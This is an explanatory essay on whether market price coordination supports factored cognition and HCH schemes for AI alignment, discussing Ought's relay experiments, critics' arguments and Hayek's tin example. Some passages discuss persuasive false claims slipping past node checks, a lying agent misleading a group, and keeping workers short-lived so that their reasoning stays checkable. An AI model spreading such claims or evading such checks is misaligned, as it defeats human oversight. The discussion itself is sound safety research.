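# Market Prices as Coordination Without Global Understanding, and What They Show About Decomposing Problems

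## The argument from markets to question-answering trees

In a market economy, people decide what to make, buy and sell mostly by looking at their own affairs and at prices. Nobody directs the whole economy or could describe it in full, yet most goods reach people who want them in roughly the right amounts. Economists treat this as a striking case of coordination without global understanding, meaning that no single mind grasps the whole problem and why the solution works. Since about 2016, some artificial intelligence researchers have studied what seems to be a related problem, which is whether many workers who each see one small piece of a hard question could answer it together when none of them understands the whole. Markets seem to be an everyday example of what these researchers hope for. How good an example they are depends on what makes markets work and how much of that a group of question-answerers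 would share.

### Questions, subquestions, answers

The researchers call their idea factored cognition, which means solving a problem by splitting it into small parts and giving each part to a worker who sees little beyond it. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from Ought, a non-profit research lab that did much of the early work, adds that the parts should be mostly independent of one another.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses long multiplication as its example. A worker has fifteen minutes and the question "What is 351 × 5019?" She asks subquestions, and other workers, who see nothing of the original question, answer them. Her split might look like this:

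```
What is 351 × 5019?          answer: 1,505,700 + 255,969 = 1,761,669
    What is 300 × 5019?      answer: 1,505,700
    What is 51 × 5019?       answer: 255,969
```

Either helper could have split her question again, for example 51 × 5019 into 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and passed back the sum. Each worker, together with her question, her time limit and the answers she receives, is a node. The top node is the worker who gets the original question, makes the first split and gives the final answer. Ought writes the scheme as f(x, n) = H(x, H<sub>limit n</sub>), meaning that a human H works on task x and may call on copies of H, up to n calls in all. Each node has a budget of calls and decides how much of it each subquestion may use.

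With no limit on n, the tree becomes HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which he first posted in January 2016. In his definition, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. One reader asked how this ever ends. It doesn't if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, but the branches can finish if he answers whatever he can and splits only the rest. Another reader gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that Hugh can't prove on his own but could prove with lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for those. The copy who gets lemma A can't prove it either and asks for three smaller lemmas, one of which the next copy proves directly.

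Nobody can build a perfect copy of Hugh, so Christiano also listed more realistic versions that replace the copy with a prediction algorithm, a program that learns from reward, or a market whose participants forecast what a human would say after consulting that same market. Markets therefore appeared early in this literature, but this one only predicts the answer at each node and does not decide how to split the question. Christiano's hunch was that the market version would probably fall short of what its participants could do.

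AI researchers wanted such trees because the answers might lie beyond one person's reach while every step stays within it. Systems are usually trained by rewarding final results, which becomes unreliable when the results are too hard for people to judge. Ought proposes to supervise the steps of reasoning instead. If a node spends fifteen minutes on a question that a person can read, that person can check the work. It is unclear how much the whole tree could then accomplish. A reader asked Christiano about a tree of ten levels in which each person has one day and ten queries, which comes to roughly 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano thought this was roughly what it would take to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the nodes could also pass references to stored material. He admitted that most people were less optimistic, and the reader replied that one day isn't enough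 even to become fluent in calculus.

That proviso about stored material matters because people use "HCH" and "factored cognition" for rather different set-ups. In the basic form, each node answers once and stores nothing. Questions go down the tree, answers come up, and nothing else passes between nodes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* describes a language-model version, in which the model answers each subquestion in a new context without the original question, so that it can't rely on stray hints in that question.

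Ought's taxonomy then adds features to the basic form. Nodes can pass pointers, which are references to stored material, such as a book that a later node opens one page at a time. A node can also send follow-up messages to a helper it has already consulted, which Christiano calls strong HCH. Workspaces can persist after an answer has been returned, so that later workers can revise them and the changes spread to the rest of the tree. Ought also tested people outside the tree format in its Relay project, which did not enforce the recursive question-and-answer structure (Ought 2018).

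### Who makes the first split?

Multiplication is an easy example because children learn how to split it in school. To split the conjecture, somebody has to see that lemmas A, B and C would be enough to prove it, and a mathematician who sees that may have done most of the work already. The standard worry is that whoever is at the top node seems to need to understand the problem in order to split it. Ought says that if the human at the top makes a mistake, the overall answer will be wrong. A worker who delegates nearly everything still has to choose a good decomposition and tell her helpers enough to act on it.

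A toy model illustrates the worry. A node starts with understanding 1, and each useful answer raises its understanding by a fraction c, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. After t questions the node's understanding is (1 + c)<sup>t</sup>, and it solves the problem once this number reaches the problem's difficulty. If c is 10%, a node with time for ten questions reaches about 2.6, while one person who can keep going for a hundred questions reaches nearly 14,000. Real progress is much less regular. But in the model, a short-lived node fails on a hard enough problem even when every helper below it answers perfectly, so making the tree bigger doesn't help.

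The top node can also delegate the splitting. It first sends down the question "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then requests the result of carrying out the approach it receives. This probably helps with some problems, but someone still has to split the question about approaches, and good later questions often depend on answers to earlier ones, which nobody has at the planning stage.

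Eliezer Yudkowsky pushed the worry further in an exchange with Christiano published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano had described to him people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of them aware of the global picture. Yudkowsky called this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. He could not see how workers who arrive knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening would ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that has no everyday metaphor, unless they blindly ran a program that none of them understood. In that case, he argued, their good intentions would be useless, because people can steer only what they understand. Christiano answered that they disagreed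 about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and that he hoped to settle the question by running tests on simple tasks where they expected different results.

### The argument itself

Markets offer a reply to the worry about the top node that doesn't have to wait for those tests. It runs as follows.

1. Markets solve problems that no participant understands.
2. They do so by dividing the work among people who each see a small part of it.
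3. So division of work needs no understanding at the top.
4. So a question-answering tree could answer a question that its top node does not understand.

Premise 1 has considerable support. Econlib (2014) describes an economics teacher making a cup of coffee. He doesn't know how to build a diesel engine or how petroleum becomes the plastic in his coffee pod, but he benefits from other people's knowledge of both. He had just taught Leonard Read's *I, Pencil*, an essay on the many people it takes to make a pencil, none of whom could make one alone. Both draw on the idea of dispersed knowledge, which is that many people hold pieces of the information needed for a good decision and nobody ever gathers it all in one place. The usual source for this idea is Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay. In a line that Ree quotes in the *London Review of Books*, Hayek described a process in which the individual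 "plays a part which he can never fully understand".

Premise 2 is also hard to deny, within its limits. Ought had a similar idea when it planned to pay people for contributions to helpful conversations. Its *Dialog Markets* calls markets a particularly efficient way to organise work, including cognitive work.

Step 3 is less clear. On a modest reading, it means only that people have sometimes divided work successfully without anyone understanding the whole, and this follows from the two premises. Step 4 needs the stronger claim that the division is what made markets succeed, because division is what a market and a tree have in common. The phrase "at the top" is also awkward, since a market doesn't have a top. Ree contrasts markets, which he describes as a net without a centre, with newspapers, which gather and distribute information through a hub. A question-answering tree looks more like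 the newspaper, because everything it produces has to pass through one worker with a time limit.

A defender of the argument has better examples than coffee and pencils. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is scathing about most attempts to split up cognitive work, grants that factorization works well in many real places. In his view, when many sellers compete to supply interchangeable products, a production problem has been factored well, and the same is true of production lines. Interchangeability matters because it limits what a buyer has to know. A carmaker who buys steel of a standard grade needs to know the grade and the price, but not which mill made it or how, and if one mill lets her down she can buy from another. "Make a car" has then become a set of smaller, clearly separated problems, and the person who uses each solution doesn't have to understand it. A node in a question-answering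 tree should be able to use the answers to its subquestions in the same way.

The defender can add that dividing work should be easier in a tree than in a market. Economists trace many market failures to participants with different interests, such as a monopolist who holds back supply or a seller who hides a defect. In HCH, every node is a copy of one person, and all the copies are trying to answer the same question. The best version of the argument for trees is then roughly that a tree of cooperative workers can answer any hard question that breaks into cleanly separable parts, and that markets show such questions are common and can be enormously complicated.

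Wentworth objects to the word "common". He argues that people's ability to factor some problems well doesn't mean they can factor problems in general, and a plan to align AI by factorization needs something fairly close to that general ability. Such a plan has to split the alignment problem into subproblems, then split those, and so on, and one subproblem that humans can't factor is enough to spoil the result. For illustration, suppose a problem has 100 necessary subproblems, each with an independent 99% chance of splitting well. The chance that all of them split well is about 37%. With 500 subproblems, it is under 1%.

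This objection seems a bit too harsh. A subproblem that nobody can split does no damage if it is small enough for one node to solve whole, and the workers may find another route that avoids it. But the objection does identify a real difference between markets and trees. In a sense, markets select which problems get solved. When nobody can find a way to make a product at a price that buyers will pay, nobody makes it, and people don't count it as a failure of coordination. They see only the production problems that could be factored. A tree has to answer whatever question it is given.

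### Price feedback, repeated trial and persistent agents

Markets do more than divide work. If their success depends on the other things they do, step 3 fails in the form that step 4 needs, however well they divide the work. Three other features matter most, and a basic question-answering tree has none of them.

In price feedback, a shortage or surplus changes a price, and the new price changes what people do. If mills can't keep up with orders, steel gets more expensive, and builders who can use timber instead switch to it. The nearest equivalent in a tree would be a signal that moves effort between branches during the work, so that more workers join a subquestion when many others turn out to depend on it. The basic tree has only budgets. A parent can give its later subquestions more or less of its budget after seeing the earlier answers, but it learns nothing about what workers in other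 branches need. The tree also has nothing like a shortage to reveal a problem, because a wrong answer looks just like a right one when it is passed up.

Wentworth argues that prices are useful even to willing copies, which have no conflicting interests to reconcile, because a price carries information about costs elsewhere that people with a single shared goal still need. Early in the Covid pandemic, the members of one shared house got tired of negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They switched to each paying the house one dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Although they trusted one another to report honestly, the charge still spared them a lot of negotiation. However, they had set it by calculation and it didn't move with demand, so the example is better evidence that prices carry information than it is for the feedback loop.

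Repeated trial means many rounds of acting, seeing the result and acting again on the same kind of problem. It probably did much to produce the clean edges in the steel example, since buyers and mills had many chances to find out which grades were worth standardising. For a tree, repeated trial would mean running it on many similar questions with known answers and changing how the nodes split them. Persistent workspaces give a weaker version, in which workers repeatedly revise their answers to one question. But revision needs some check from outside. Yudkowsky gave the example of a neural network that plays Go and picks somewhat better moves the longer it runs. If a second network is trained to imitate the result of a long run, and the process is repeated from there, the play need not keep improving, because the procedure doesn't measure whether the network is getting better at Go. Christiano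 agreed that this kind of amplification can't beat letting a human think for as long as she likes, but he didn't see that as a strong objection, since he expects humans to converge on good enough answers eventually.

A persistent agent is a participant that carries memory, wealth or reputation from one round to the next. A mill that ships bad steel loses customers, and a trader with poor judgement ends up with less money to trade. These consequences help with credit assignment, which means working out which contributors helped a joint result and which harmed it. In a tree, a persistent agent would be a node that lasts beyond its first answer and has a track record that other nodes can consult. Strong HCH supplies some of the memory but no track record, and it is hard to see how a track record would help tell nodes apart in a tree of identical copies. Ought considered rewards for real workers,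 who differ in ability and motivation. It suggested occasionally using the system itself to work out what a contribution deserved, and learning to predict those judgements from signals that are easier to obtain.

A system can have some of these features without the others. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes language models that trade on whether a proposition is true, with a market maker that keeps posting new prices. The scheme has a moving price and many rounds of trading, but it also allows traders who can't see past information. The paper counts this as a safety advantage because such traders can't scheme over the long term. Ought had a similar reason for using short-lived workers. If no worker stays long enough to form a private understanding of the problem, everything that shaped the answer is on the page for somebody to check. Adding persistent agents to a tree would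 make it more like a market, but some of what shaped the answer could no longer be checked.

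## Ought's relay programming experiment and its critics

In the autumn of 2018, Ought ran an experiment called Relay, using programmers as short-lived workers. Each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed it to another who had seen none of the earlier work. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, came up with the idea for the experiment, and Ben Goldhaber ran it for Ought. Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe it in *solving math problems by relay*.

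The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that take both mathematical insight and a working program. One simple problem asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got only the problem. Each later player also inherited a shared Google document with notes and an editor with the code so far, and could change either. The chain ended when a player's program produced the correct answer, which the website checks automatically.

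The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for a combined 48 hours and solved four of the 40 problems they started. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, people working alone could solve 32 problems in 48 hours, so the relay looks much worse than solo work.

But the comparison isn't quite fair. Nobody ran a rigorous solo version, and Ought admitted in its report that December that some volunteers could not have solved these problems alone either. Players also divided their time among many problems. By Ought's count, 15 of the 40 got fewer than five turns, or less than fifty minutes of work, and a competent person might have needed that long too. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" for puzzles of this kind.

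The chains' results varied widely. On a problem called Prize Strings, players built on one another's work and found the answer in three turns. Thirteen attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange ended within a hundred-millionth of the right answer. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, ran to 41 players, or nearly seven hours, and failed. This puzzle concerns numbers in which neighbouring digits differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. The program tracked which digits a number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The error stayed in the code to the end because ten minutes was too little time to understand both the puzzle and the program and then find the mistake.

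A player who commented on the Goldhaber and Evans write-up recalled that the document sometimes ran to ten pages with no clear next step, and reading it used up the ten minutes. The player's best turns came when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast primality test, which the player could write without understanding the rest. A primality test is like steel of a standard grade because the next person can use it without knowing how it works. Finding a bug is much less self-contained because the mistake could be anywhere.

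John Wentworth heard a bleaker version from a participant. As he retells it, players had about five minutes each (he says he isn't sure), the document was mostly useless and people kept repeating work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. This matches the official account only in part, though Wentworth thought the two basically agreed. The actual time limit was ten minutes. Goldhaber and Evans describe messy documents but don't mention a lone solver, and the Prize Strings players did build on one another's work. Wentworth also remembers hearing about the experiment as a future plan in the summer of 2019, more than half a year after it had ended, so he may have been thinking of Ought's later tests with trees.

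### What the relay lacked

Relay players could see the whole problem and everything others had written, whereas a node in a tree is given only its own subquestion. They also worked one after another, so a bad line of code reached everyone who came later, while a bad answer in a tree reaches only the nodes above it.

Ought tested trees separately, with software called Mosaic. Late in 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions, usually allowing 90 seconds per node. Nearly all used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. Ought was reluctant to draw conclusions, but thought factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. It also came to think that time pressure made the problems harder than necessary, and that limiting how much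 each worker can read and write, for example to 400 characters, would make a better test.

Unlike a basic tree, the relay had an outside check. Players could learn from the website whether an answer was right, but not which line was wrong, so the check was little help to the 41 people with the bug.

Otherwise the relay had almost none of the features of a market. No price or reward drew players towards a problem that was nearly finished. Players also had few chances to try again, since the 281 turns Ought counted average fewer than three per volunteer. People needed several turns before they stopped trying to make as much progress as possible themselves and started preparing the work for the next player. The players were also mostly strangers. Someone who introduced a bug lost nothing, and later players had no way of knowing whose code to trust.

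Ought tried to fix some of this. In both experiments, it wanted mostly the same people to return so that they could get good at splitting problems. In Mosaic, it also had to decide which node should get the next worker, which prices would determine in a market. It had planned to leave this to human managers, but they found the job harder than expected, so it built an automatic scheduler that spreads work evenly across the top-level questions.

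A chain of people can improve something that none of them understands. In the discussion of the relay, Goldhaber pointed to an experiment in which each person could give the next only limited instructions for using a tool, yet the strategies still improved. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they then stopped experimenting too early. Presumably it helped that people could try the tool and see how well it did, which is much richer feedback than "wrong answer".

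So the relay is weak evidence about trees and even weaker evidence about markets. When a reader asked Goldhaber what he had learned from it about factored cognition, he replied that there wasn't much to conclude, because the fault could have been in the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

### Honest workers and persuasive mistakes

Wentworth had reason to be pessimistic even without the relay. He thinks anyone who has done office work at a company with more than a dozen people already knows how badly humans split up problems, and he calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". Its defenders answer that everyone in HCH is honestly trying to help, but Wentworth says the same is true of most real bureaucrats.

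His most interesting argument is about which messages reach the top. Suppose that a node deep in the tree drops its task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument for it. If the argument is catchy, the node above may pass it on, and so may the next one, whether or not it is true. A huge tree will produce an enormous number of such messages, and the catchiest will reach the top even if nobody lies.

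How serious this is depends on how well the nodes check what they receive. Suppose every node asks ten subquestions, one bottom-level answer in a thousand contains a catchy false claim, and each node on the way up catches such a claim with probability c. If answers pass through d nodes on their way to the top, the expected number of false claims that get through is

0.001 × (10 × (1 − c))<sup>d</sup>

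With d = 10 and nodes that catch 80% of false claims, about one gets through. With nodes that catch 95%, the expected number is about one in a million. The threshold is 90%, and below it deeper trees do worse. The formula also assumes that the nodes' judgements are independent, which favours HCH, because if one copy of Hugh falls for an argument, the next probably will too.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) gives some evidence on this from groups of language-model agents. Each agent sees part of the evidence, and the group has to recover a fact together. When all the agents were honest, 99 of 360 runs failed to produce a majority for the truth, mostly because the agents reached no consensus. When one agent with key evidence lied, 309 runs failed, and in about half of those the majority settled on a false answer. Honest groups therefore failed to agree more often than they agreed on something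 false, which is a bit better than Wentworth's argument would suggest. But discussion amplified whatever direction the early evidence had taken and didn't reliably correct the lie. An honest mistake backed by a good argument might spread in much the same way.

Which agents are well connected also matters. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports that true claims spread more easily when the most prominent agents were also the capable ones, and made-up claims did when they weren't. In a tree of identical copies, no copy is more capable than the others, so none would be a better choice for a prominent position.

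### Would copies do better than colleagues?

Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected the relay to go badly. Shlegeris's sample puzzle was to find the smallest cube for which exactly five permutations of its digits are cubes. Shah guessed that a relay would take over fifty times as long to solve it as he would alone, or more than 250 hours and 1,500 players. He thought that on an easier problem, the fifth player might ignore the earlier notes and work out the answer. But he doubts that human failures are much evidence about AI systems.

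Shah said that typical bureaucrats don't seem to share the goals of their bureaucracy, while copies of one model could all be trying to do the task. Wentworth answered that the workers in these proposals imitate humans and would bring human habits, such as a reflex to hide evidence against their own answers. Shah was instead imagining a worker with roughly human competence but without all the other human wants. He conceded that getting such a worker may be the hard part.

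Copies also make good working rules easier to set up. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, so the effort grows with the number of people, but the designer of an AI tree can work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every node. Shah suspected that the relay players would have done significantly better with a protocol designed in advance. Wentworth accepted this point and said that if the success of trees depends on protocols, testing them on humans should be a high priority.

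They did not agree about size either. Shah pointed out that after a hundred rounds of training in which each agent can ask two subquestions, the result approximates a bureaucracy of 2<sup>100</sup> agents, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that people could defend almost anything by saying the trend might reverse at some enormous size. Wentworth's argument is probably stronger. Shah agrees that size is a reason for optimism only if each enlargement makes the tree at least slightly better, and he expected that mostly because of the other advantages of copies, not size itself.

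Steven Byrnes has an objection that would apply even to perfectly cooperative copies. He grants that ten people can design a better widget than any one of them, but in his experience on engineering teams, they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until their understandings of the project heavily overlap. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once somebody realises the customer wanted something slightly different. He expects that the same project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it. He compares factored cognition to presenting a report at a meeting and then leaving, so you aren't there when you would have had something important to add.

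Byrnes's examples also show a limit on what prices can do. When lasers become expensive, buyers look for a substitute, but somebody has to know enough about both lasers and algorithms to see that one could replace the other. A market needs only a few such people, because others will copy them or buy from them. In a basic tree, nobody stays long enough to gain that knowledge.

### The relay with language models

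Researchers can now run relays in which every player has the same skill. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares a single agent, which plays eight lives in a game world and remembers them all, with a chain of eight agents, which play one life each and inherit only a 300-character note. After eight lives, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four. The notes lost between 19% and 48% of what an agent gains from its history, depending on the model, and the loss occurred with stronger models too.

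When each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing the agent did not by itself hurt performance. The researchers also tried a version in which players still saw only 300 characters, but the writer of the note could read the complete record. In the worlds with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. Some rules only become visible over several lives, and a writer who has only one life and an old note will miss them.

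This result both supports and weakens the argument from markets. A chain seems able to do without persistent agents if it has a persistent record, which favors trees with stored material. But short notes worked much better when their writer had read everything, and the tree was supposed to work without any such worker.

Some tasks lose much less information at the handover. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) divides one set of tasks between an agent that explores and an agent that acts. The explorer has to pass on only which objects matter and where they are, so a short note is nearly enough. In a set of record-keeping tasks, the second agent needs exact record numbers, timestamps and email addresses, which a summary easily drops. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a similar problem in a coding assistant that continues long jobs from its own notes. Plain summaries worked poorly, and step-by-step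 accounts with pieces of code worked better. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats handovers as a trade-off. A fresh agent avoids the burden of a long working history but loses some information because it starts from a summary.

The 41-player bug suggests that checking matters at least as much as note-taking. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides a task into single steps, gives each agent only what it needs for its own step, and corrects errors at every step. It also discards answers whose form suggests an error. Without correction, agents that make one mistake in a thousand steps would have practically no chance of completing a million without an error. The result is good evidence that workers who see almost nothing of a task can complete it. However, the designers had defined the steps in advance, so no agent had to work out how to divide the task.

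In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the model splits the task itself by calling further models on parts of a long text. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction study, cites a rise from 44.0% to 56.5% for GPT-5 on a test in which nearly every entry of a long dataset affects the answer. That is a real gain from a small tree of calls, but work that goes entry by entry is very easy to split, so the result is only weak evidence about Byrnes's laser example.

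### Learning between rounds, or a society

The relay also left out the training that Christiano had planned to combine with the tree. In iterated distillation and amplification, a weak model answers questions with help from copies of itself, arranged in a tree. Developers then train a new model to give the tree's answers directly, and copies of that model make up the next tree. A reader of Wentworth's criticism replied that the agents near the top would therefore come from later rounds and be far more capable than the first ones. On this view, one tree can fail to solve important problems as long as the next does better.

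Training of this kind does add learning across rounds, but it lacks a market's penalty for being wrong. A firm that misjudges its customers loses money, however convincing its reasons were, whereas a model trained on the tree's answers learns to reproduce them, including any catchy false claims that reached the top. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar risk among agents with memories. Honest agents may accept a planted claim, remember it and publish it again, so the belief can persist after whoever planted it has left. To keep false claims from persisting through training, developers would probably have to check some of the tree's answers against the world in every round.

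Wentworth suggested dropping the bureaucracy. He thought most copies of himself in such a tree would politely refuse to take part. He was more hopeful about copies living in something like a society, where they would form small teams that work in person, use forums to talk between teams, put bounties on problems, hire independent contractors and run secondary markets on people's attempts to win the bounties. He would be much more optimistic still if they could run experiments. Much of this supplies what the basic tree lacks, since a bounty is a kind of price, a contractor can build a reputation and a forum keeps a record. Wentworth doesn't entirely trust the picture, because most people probably think a society of themselves would work better than the real one, and he expects most of them are wrong.

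Another reader thought that strong HCH could support such a society in principle if workers could be relied on to pass the right pointers, which they can't. Shah thought that a coalition of Shahs would do much better than a single Shah, as long as they had time to learn a protocol and adapt it to their needs. The relay volunteers had fewer than three turns each, which didn't give them time to do this.

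## The tin market: how much one price tells its users

Players in the relay sometimes inherited ten pages of notes and still didn't know what to do next. Tin buyers, by contrast, coordinate with thousands of strangers and mostly need only one number, the price. The standard explanation comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which he wrote as part of a long debate about whether a central board could plan an economy.

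### Knowledge of time and place

Nobody ever knows everything needed to work out the best use of an economy's resources, because that knowledge is dispersed and the pieces often contradict each other. Hayek therefore first sets aside the easier problem, in which one mind knows every resource, preference and method of production. In that case the best use of the resources would follow by logic, and economists had already worked out the conditions it must satisfy.

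Hayek grants that a board of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he is more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows of a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper makes a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. He thinks such knowledge is as useful to society as knowing a better technique, although people tend to look down on those who profit from it.

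Hayek gives two reasons for not sending all these facts to the board. The first is that they change too quickly. Planning would be much easier if a planner could fix detailed plans for years ahead, but a factory keeps running only because people adjust every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. The second is that a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details to produce a total. Suppose a report gives the country's stock of tin as 500 tons. A can maker who runs out tomorrow needs to know that 40 of those tons are in a warehouse down the road and pure enough for cans, which the total doesn't show. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions that depend on such details.

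This part of the argument has probably weakened since 1945, because a modern company can track every pallet it owns. The economist Daron Acemoglu has asked whether Hayek would accept central planning if planners had enough computing power. Kiesling, in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, replies that computation was never the main problem, because some of the knowledge doesn't exist until somebody has to choose. Most people couldn't say what they would pay for a can of sparkling water, but they find out when they have walked five miles in the sun and reach a café that sells it. Better records help a planner keep track of the tin in a warehouse, but they don't help with this kind of knowledge.

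Hayek's distinction also matters for question-answering trees, because a tree usually starts with all the relevant facts in one place, which he says an economy can't do. Whoever asks "What is 351 × 5019?" gives the top node everything it needs. The copies of Hugh in HCH all know the same things, and they divide the work because each has little time. So a market's success at using scattered facts is only indirect evidence that a tree can work out the answer to a fully stated question.

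### A mine closes

The man on the spot knows his own business, but he also has to fit his decisions to everyone else's. Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a source of tin has disappeared, or somebody has found a new use for tin. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users then economise, and most don't need to know which of the two happened, or where.

The effects spread well beyond the people who buy tin. Some can makers switch to aluminium, which raises its price, so a few makers of window frames switch to timber. The frame makers may never have heard of the mine. Hayek writes that the whole acts as one market because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap", and not because anyone surveys the whole field. The can maker watches the prices of tin and aluminium, and the frame maker watches those of aluminium and timber, so the price of aluminium connects them. Nodes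 in different branches of a basic tree have no such overlap.

In an invented example, tin sells for p thousand dollars per ton. Can makers buy 20 − 0.5p tons a week, solder makers buy 25 − p and bronze makers buy 30 − 2.5p, for a total of 75 − 4p. If the mines supply 55 tons a week, the market-clearing price, at which buyers want exactly what sellers offer, is 5. If a mine then closes and supply falls to 43 tons, 75 − 4p must equal 43, so the price rises to 8.

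| | Tons at price 5 | Tons at price 8 | Cut | Value lost | Value lost if each cuts 4 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can makers | 17.5 | 16 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 6.5 = 9.75 | 4 × 9 = 36 |
| Solder makers | 20 | 17 | 3 | 3 × 6.5 = 19.5 | 4 × 7 = 28 |
| Bronze makers | 17.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 × 6.5 = 48.75 | 4 × 5.8 = 23.2 |
| Total | 55 | 43 | 12 | 78 | 87.2 |

The lost value is what the tin was worth to the people who gave it up. When the price rises from 5 to 8, the first bit of tin a user gives up was worth 5 per ton to them and the last bit was worth 8, so the average is 6.5. The last column shows what happens if an official orders each group to cut 4 tons. Can makers would be left with 13.5 tons, an amount they would choose only at a price of 13, so their average loss is (5 + 13) / 2 = 9 per ton given up. The same calculation gives 7 for solder makers and 5.8 for bronze makers.

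Under the price, bronze makers cut most because they can most easily do without tin. No other way of sharing out 43 tons loses less than 78, because everyone's last ton is worth 8, so moving a ton from one user to another gains nothing. After the official's order, can makers would pay 13 for another ton, while bronze makers value their last ton at 6.6. If the official let them trade, bronze makers would sell 3.5 tons to the others, and everyone would end up with the same amount as under the price. Cutting everyone by the same percentage loses about 87.0, which is hardly better than the order.

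The price saves only about a tenth of the loss here, and an official who knew the three formulas, which contain just six numbers, could have done equally well. Hayek would reply that real users have no fixed formula to send in, because what a bronze maker can do without depends on this week's orders and on what happens to be in the yard. With the price, nobody has to send in such information. The bronze maker needs only the number 8 and knowledge of the bronze business, provided that something moves the price to 8. If the mine had stayed open but a new industry had started buying 12 tons at a price of 8, all three groups would have made the same cuts.

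### How short can the messages be?

Hayek gave no proof that prices need less communication than other methods. Leonid Hurwicz, a former student of his in London, made the claim precise enough to prove. In 1960 he described an economic system as an exchange of messages. Each person starts out knowing only their own preferences, possessions and production methods. People then exchange messages according to fixed rules, and the final messages determine who gets what. Markets and central planning both fit this description, so we can compare the size of their messages.

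The comparison is simplest if somebody announces a complete proposal, which each person accepts or rejects by looking only at their own affairs. In a market, the proposal is a list of prices and trades. With L goods there are L − 1 prices, because one good serves as money. Each person's trade also takes L − 1 numbers, because the prices determine what they pay, and the last person's trade follows from everyone else's. For N people the total is

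(L − 1) + (N − 1)(L − 1) = N(L − 1)

The tin example has two goods, tin and money. If we count each group of users as one person and the mines as another, the total is four numbers: the price and the amount each of the three groups buys. But Segal (2006) points out in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* that if people had to describe their preferences in full, no finite list of numbers would generally be enough.

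Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, showed that, roughly, no other process can reach efficient outcomes across the same range of economies with smaller messages than the market uses. An outcome is efficient if no change could help one person without hurting another. They had to rule out packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324, because a single number could then carry any amount of information. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, found that the result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he considers best, and fails under others.

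Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, proved that the competitive market is the only process that reaches the minimum, given some technical conditions and a rule that nobody may end up worse off than they started. One process he compared with the market maximises a particular measure of total welfare under the same rule. It needs at least NL numbers, which would be eight instead of four in an economy the size of the tin example. Without the rule, other processes can tie with the market. For instance, everyone could distort their preferences in some agreed way and then trade as usual.

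These results are strong, but they assume that goods can be divided into any quantity, however small, and that people prefer a mixture of goods to extremes. They also cover only the communication needed to check an existing proposal, and finding the right one can take far more.

Prices don't depend on selfishness, though. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) showed for a much wider class of problems that any method that finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it, even if everyone reports truthfully. Hayek had similarly argued that even a single mind with all the data would attach a numerical value to each scarce resource, to avoid solving the whole problem again after every small change. This supports Wentworth's view that prices would be useful even to willing copies. If a tree of honest nodes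 found the best way to divide its working time among branches, its messages would contain something like a price for that time. But most of what a tree has to do isn't allocation, and the theorem doesn't help with tasks such as checking whether a lemma is true.

### When the parts interact

The tin example is easy because the value of a ton of tin to a can maker doesn't depend on which other goods the can maker manages to buy. In other markets, a good's value often does depend on what else the buyer gets. Suppose a government sells two radio licences, one for the north of the country and one for the south. A national operator values the pair at 12 million dollars and has no use for one alone. A local operator wants only one, doesn't care which, and would pay up to 8 million dollars for it.

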